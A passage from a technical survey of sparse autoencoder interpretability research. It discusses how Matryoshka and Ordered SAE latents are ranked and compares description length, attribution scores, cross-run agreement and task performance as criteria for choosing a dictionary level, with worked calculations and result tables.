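On Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 4,096 latents, the correlation for Ordered SAEs was close to 0.8. For Matryoshka SAEs with fixed cut-offs, it was close to 0 among the first 128 latents, which formed a single group, and rose to around 0.5 when later groups were included. So latents have a partly reproducible order, but in the fixed version it appears only between groups whose boundaries the researchers chose. These results are evidence that latents can be ranked, but not that the ranking has natural breaks. However, the later latents of Ordered SAEs matched less well between runs than those of Matryoshka SAEs.

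The ranking also may not run from general to specific. Wang and colleagues state a theorem that, under ideal conditions, an Ordered SAE recovers the true features in order of frequency. The theorem doesn't account for how strongly features fire. Suppose one feature occurs alone in half of the inputs at strength 1, and a second, perpendicular feature occurs alone in 40% of them at strength 2. Putting the more frequent feature first removes an average squared error of 0.5, while putting the rarer one first removes 1.6, so training would put the rarer one first. For the same reason, a specific feature that fires strongly, such as one for a common legal notice, could come before a general concept.

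The order also depends on the training text. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs for the small model Pythia-70M on two large text collections, and the order agreed less between collections than within one, by about 0.1 to 0.2. The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* proposes that a model's true features should be a property of its weights, recognisable without the full dataset. Levels that shift with the training text do not meet this standard. Nesting also doesn't guarantee the same features at different sparsity settings, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*.

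A stable ranking would be useful even without natural breaks, because researchers would only have to choose how far down the list to read, not which list to make. But Wang and colleagues used the same distribution of cut-offs for the Ordered SAE as for the Matryoshka SAEs in their Gemma-2-2B experiment, and they warn that performance is sensitive to that distribution. It is still unknown whether a different distribution would produce the same ranking.

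## Can anything other than human judgement choose the level?

Even if latents had a stable ranking, researchers would still have to decide how far down the list to read. They could base that decision on a metric that can be calculated without anyone interpreting the latents. The main candidates are the length of the description a dictionary gives, its latents' effect on the model's predictions, their agreement between training runs, and their performance on a task.

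### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a dictionary as a code for sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits which latents are active and how strongly, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activation. The best dictionary needs the fewest bits while keeping the error within a set tolerance. If $D$ is the number of latents and $B$ the number of bits used for each strength, the message for one token needs at most about

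$$L_0 (B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, where $\log_2 D$ is the cost of naming one active latent. The decoder costs bits too, but the sender transmits it only once, so its share becomes negligible with enough data.

Suppose a dictionary has 1,024 latents, 40 of them active, and $B$ is 7. Each active latent takes 17 bits, for a total of 680. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, each active latent takes 23 bits, so the wider dictionary gives a shorter message only if it reaches the same error with 29 or fewer active latents. If sparsity were the only criterion, the wider dictionary would be better even with 39.

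For a public GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 activations directly. A dictionary at the other extreme has one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for it, but their formula gives about 2,006, which is still more than 1,405. The comparison slightly favours the SAE because, unlike the alternatives, it loses 7% of the variance.

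To select a dictionary, they fix the tolerance, train SAEs of many widths to meet it, round the strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows, and keep the SAE with the shortest description. They tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Narrow dictionaries with many active latents learned dots and small fragments, while very wide and sparse ones learned latents that resembled whole digits. The dictionary with the shortest description was between these extremes and learned strokes that several digits share. The researchers did not build a preference for strokes into the procedure, but they did judge strokes to be the meaningful parts. They did not run the selection on a language model.

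### Splitting and hierarchy in bits

Description length also gives a rule for when a combined latent is worth having. Suppose features A and B are each present in 10% of inputs. One dictionary has a latent for each. Another has three latents that never fire together: one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both. The second always has the lower L0. Telling the receiver whether a latent with firing probability $p$ is active takes an average of

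$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits, which gives these totals:

| Inputs with both A and B | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent features) | 0.938 bits | 0.954 bits |
| 5% | 0.938 bits | 0.859 bits |

The rule combines the two features only when more than about 2.5% of inputs contain both. Below that, it keeps them separate, even though the sparsity penalty would combine them.

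However, the rule doesn't always keep independent features apart. If all nine coloured shapes are equally common, the six simple latents need 5.51 bits and the nine combined ones need 4.53, so the rule selects combined latents such as "blue square".

For hierarchies, suppose half of all inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird.

| Dictionary | Bits |
|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", sent separately | 1.81 |
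| "Bird" and "animal other than a bird" | 1.62 |
| "Animal", then "bird" only if "animal" is active | 1.50 |

The second dictionary is a case of complete absorption, and its description is shorter than the first's. So in a dictionary without links, minimizing description length favors absorption, just as the sparsity penalty does. The third dictionary has the shortest description. This agrees with Ayonrinde and colleagues, who recommended tree-shaped dictionaries before the H-SAE and the Tree SAE appeared.

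These rankings depend on the code. All three animal dictionaries convey the same facts, and a sender who exploited every dependency between latents would need 1.5 bits with any of them, and 3.17 bits for a coloured shape with either shape dictionary. The differences arise because each latent, or each tree of latents, is sent as a separate message. Ayonrinde and colleagues require separate messages because people can't keep track of every interaction between latents, so the criterion already contains an assumption about human readers.

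### The tolerance decides

The researcher still has to choose how much error to tolerate. With $B$ at 7, the formula's result rises steadily with width, from 584 bits for the narrowest of the eight GPT-2 dictionaries used for stitching to 1,035 for the widest. Choosing the fewest bits therefore always means choosing the narrowest dictionary whose error is acceptable.

| Largest squared error allowed | Width selected | Bits per token |
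|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1,536 | 695 |
| 2.0 | 3,072 | 788 |
| 1.5 | 12,288 | 904 |
| 1.2 | 98,304 | 1,035 |

The full procedure would train many dictionaries to each error tolerance, and a wider, sparser one could sometimes have the shortest description. Within a single Matryoshka SAE, an outer level never has a shorter description than an inner one, because it keeps every active latent of the levels inside it and may add more. For the 36,864-latent dictionary of Bussmann and colleagues, the description length rises from about 400 bits at the innermost level to about 709 at full width. Researchers can use description length to compare two Matryoshka SAEs with different cut-offs, but they can't use it to choose a level within one of them until somebody has decided how much error is acceptable.

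The result also depends on the precision of the strengths. With $B$ at 3 instead of 7, the comparison in the first example reverses, since 40 active latents out of 1,024 take 520 bits and 29 out of 65,536 take 551.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses an analysis of this kind to determine the required accuracy too. It replaces single directions with blocks, small groups of directions that switch on together, so that one concept can cover a region of activation space. Reconstruction alone favours large blocks. Measured by description length, blocks did better than single directions on the image model DINOv3, and the recovered concepts typically had two to four dimensions. The number of directions that make up a concept is a separate choice from how general the concept should be.

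### Effect on the model's predictions

One could instead select latents by how much they affect the network's output. *Iterative Distillation for Feature-Consistent Sparse Autoencoders*, by Martin-Linares and Ling, applies this idea to Matryoshka SAEs. The preprint was titled *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*.

They score each latent by gradient times activation. For token $u$, let $g_u$ be the gradient of the next-token loss, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in the activation vector. If latent $j$ fires at strength $a_{u,j}$ and has a decoder direction $d_j$ of length 1, its score is

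$$A_j = Q_{0.99}\left( \left| a_{u,j} \; (g_u \cdot d_j) \right| \right)$$

where $Q_{0.99}$ is the 99th percentile over the sampled tokens. A high percentile rewards latents that repeatedly have a large effect, without letting one unusual token decide.

Each cycle trains a Matryoshka SAE, scores the latents used in its smallest reconstruction, and keeps the smallest group that accounts for 90% of the total score. The next cycle freezes that group's encoder directions and learns everything else from scratch. In a seven-cycle run on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 197 of the 65,536 latents (0.3%) survived the selection in both of the last two cycles.

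As a control, Martin-Linares and Ling trained a model with 197 random encoder directions in place of the selected ones. Use of the random directions fell towards zero during training, while the selected directions stayed in use. This shows that the selected directions are useful, but random directions are easy to beat. A comparison with the 197 most frequent latents would show whether selecting by gradient works better than selecting by frequency.

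Several settings remain open. Raising the 90% threshold steadily improved reconstruction, with no clear levelling off, so the results gave no basis for choosing a particular value. L0 mattered more. Few latents survived from cycle to cycle at L0 values of 20 to 80, many survived at 160 and 320, and training broke down at 640. The score is also only a first-order estimate of a latent's effect. Switching latents off would measure the effect more directly but take more computation.

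The method never compares levels, because every candidate comes from the innermost level or the group already selected. Extending it to the outer levels would require a different score, because a latent that fires on fewer than 1% of tokens has a 99th percentile of zero, however much it matters when it fires. Latents in the outer levels usually fire far less often than that, so nearly all of them would score zero, and a latent for a rare but dangerous topic would be among the first discarded.

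### Agreement between training runs

If two training runs find the same latent from different random starting points, it is less likely to be an accident of training. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely report this agreement. Their measure pairs every latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairing $\pi$ that gives the highest average similarity:

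$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{D} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \left| \cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}) \right|$$

A value of 1 means the dictionaries contain the same directions, apart from order and sign. The table gives each design's highest score across sparsity settings.

| Design | Pythia-160M, 16,384 latents | Gemma-2-2B, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
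| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Annealing | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Matryoshka SAEs agree less between runs than the BatchTopK SAEs they are built on, but the agreement scores are averages over whole dictionaries. An innermost level of 2,048 latents would make up only 3% of the Gemma-2-2B dictionary, so it could be very consistent between runs without raising the average much.

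Experiments on artificial data give some reason to think that agreement could identify the right width. TopK SAEs had an agreement score of about 0.97 when they had as many latents as features. With 160 latents for 80 features, the score was 0.77, because several latents could represent the same feature equally well. With 80 latents for 800 features, it was 0.60. However, these results came from different datasets, and the features within each dataset were equally common.

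When Song and colleagues made some groups of features more common than others, the SAE gave the common groups more than their share of latents. A group that was twice as common received about 2.6 times as many. A dictionary can therefore have too many latents for common features and too few for rare ones, in which case no single width suits both.

On Pythia-160M, average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent, so a criterion based on agreement will tend to select small dictionaries of common features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of latents matched between runs of an SAE with 15 latents, compared with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found with 131,000 latents. Fifteen latents may suit that paper's purpose, but they can't describe everything in a layer. Someone still has to decide how to weigh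 agreement against coverage.

Feature stability also depends on L0. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of features were stable across seeds at $K = 64$, 56% at 128 and almost none at 256. It also used six statistics from a single run to predict which features were stable. Given one stable and one unstable feature, they ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time, so researchers may not always need to train several dictionaries to identify stable features.

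*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that unstable features rarely reappear individually in another run, but together they span nearly the same subspace. Each run seems to divide this shared subspace into different features. A measure that compares latents one by one would miss this agreement, so the researcher has to decide whether to compare latents or subspaces.

Changing the training text is a harder test than changing the seed. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on five text collections and found that any two shared 26–59% of their features. With principal component analysis, the overlap was mostly 0% and never more than 15%. This is better evidence that some latents reflect the network, but it identifies individual latents, not a level.

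### Performance on a task

Leask and colleagues advise picking the dictionary size that suits the task, which makes task performance the criterion. The effect of size varied across their probing datasets, so the best size can differ from one task to the next.

The choice of level also depends on how many latents a test allows. A researcher who can use only one latent to detect punctuation needs a general punctuation latent. If the researcher can use five, separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks might do nearly as well.

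In a Matryoshka SAE, this criterion has the opposite problem to description length. The full dictionary contains every inner latent, so its best single latent is at least as accurate as the best one at any inner level, on the examples used to choose the latents. Accuracy alone therefore can't favour an inner level. It can identify the best latent for one task and the group that latent comes from, but this doesn't determine a level for the whole dictionary.

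Comparing tasks also requires labels or a measurable goal. With labels, a researcher can train a probe directly on the activations. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* cites results from *SAEBench* in which such probes often matched or beat SAE latents. The criterion is therefore easiest to apply when labels are available, which is also when a dictionary is least needed. Small differences in score may also be noise, as Chanin's audit showed.

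### Do the criteria agree?

None of these studies scores the levels of one nested dictionary by all four criteria. Separate experiments on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B suggest that the criteria would often conflict. Nesting greatly reduced absorption, but Matryoshka SAEs were less consistent between runs than BatchTopK SAEs. A researcher would therefore choose the nested design over BatchTopK for detecting first letters, but not for repeatability.

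The best L0 also differs between the two studies. Song and colleagues found that agreement between Matryoshka SAEs was highest at an L0 of 80. Martin-Linares and Ling found that few latents survived from cycle to cycle at 80, but many did at 160 and 320. Both studies measure a form of repeatability, but Song and colleagues compare independent runs and count every latent equally, while Martin-Linares and Ling pass encoder directions from one distillation cycle to the next and consider only influential latents.

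None of the four criteria has been properly tested against human ratings. In the closest experiment, Song and colleagues had a language model compare the descriptions of paired latents from two runs. The descriptions scored 8.28 out of 10 for similarity of meaning when the latents' directions were most similar, and 1.71 when they were least similar. This shows that latents with similar directions tend to get similar descriptions, but not that people would find those latents useful or choose the same level. Other evidence suggests conflict. The information measure that Bricken and colleagues tried in 2023 did not match their own inspection of the latents, and distillation improved absorption scores but made latents harder to describe at the lowest L0.

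Even agreement between the three criteria could mislead, because they all tend to favour coarse levels, whether or not the network itself has a coarse level. Within a nested dictionary, minimising description length always selects the innermost level that meets the tolerance. The 99th-percentile score gives no credit to rare latents, and agreement between runs is highest for common latents.
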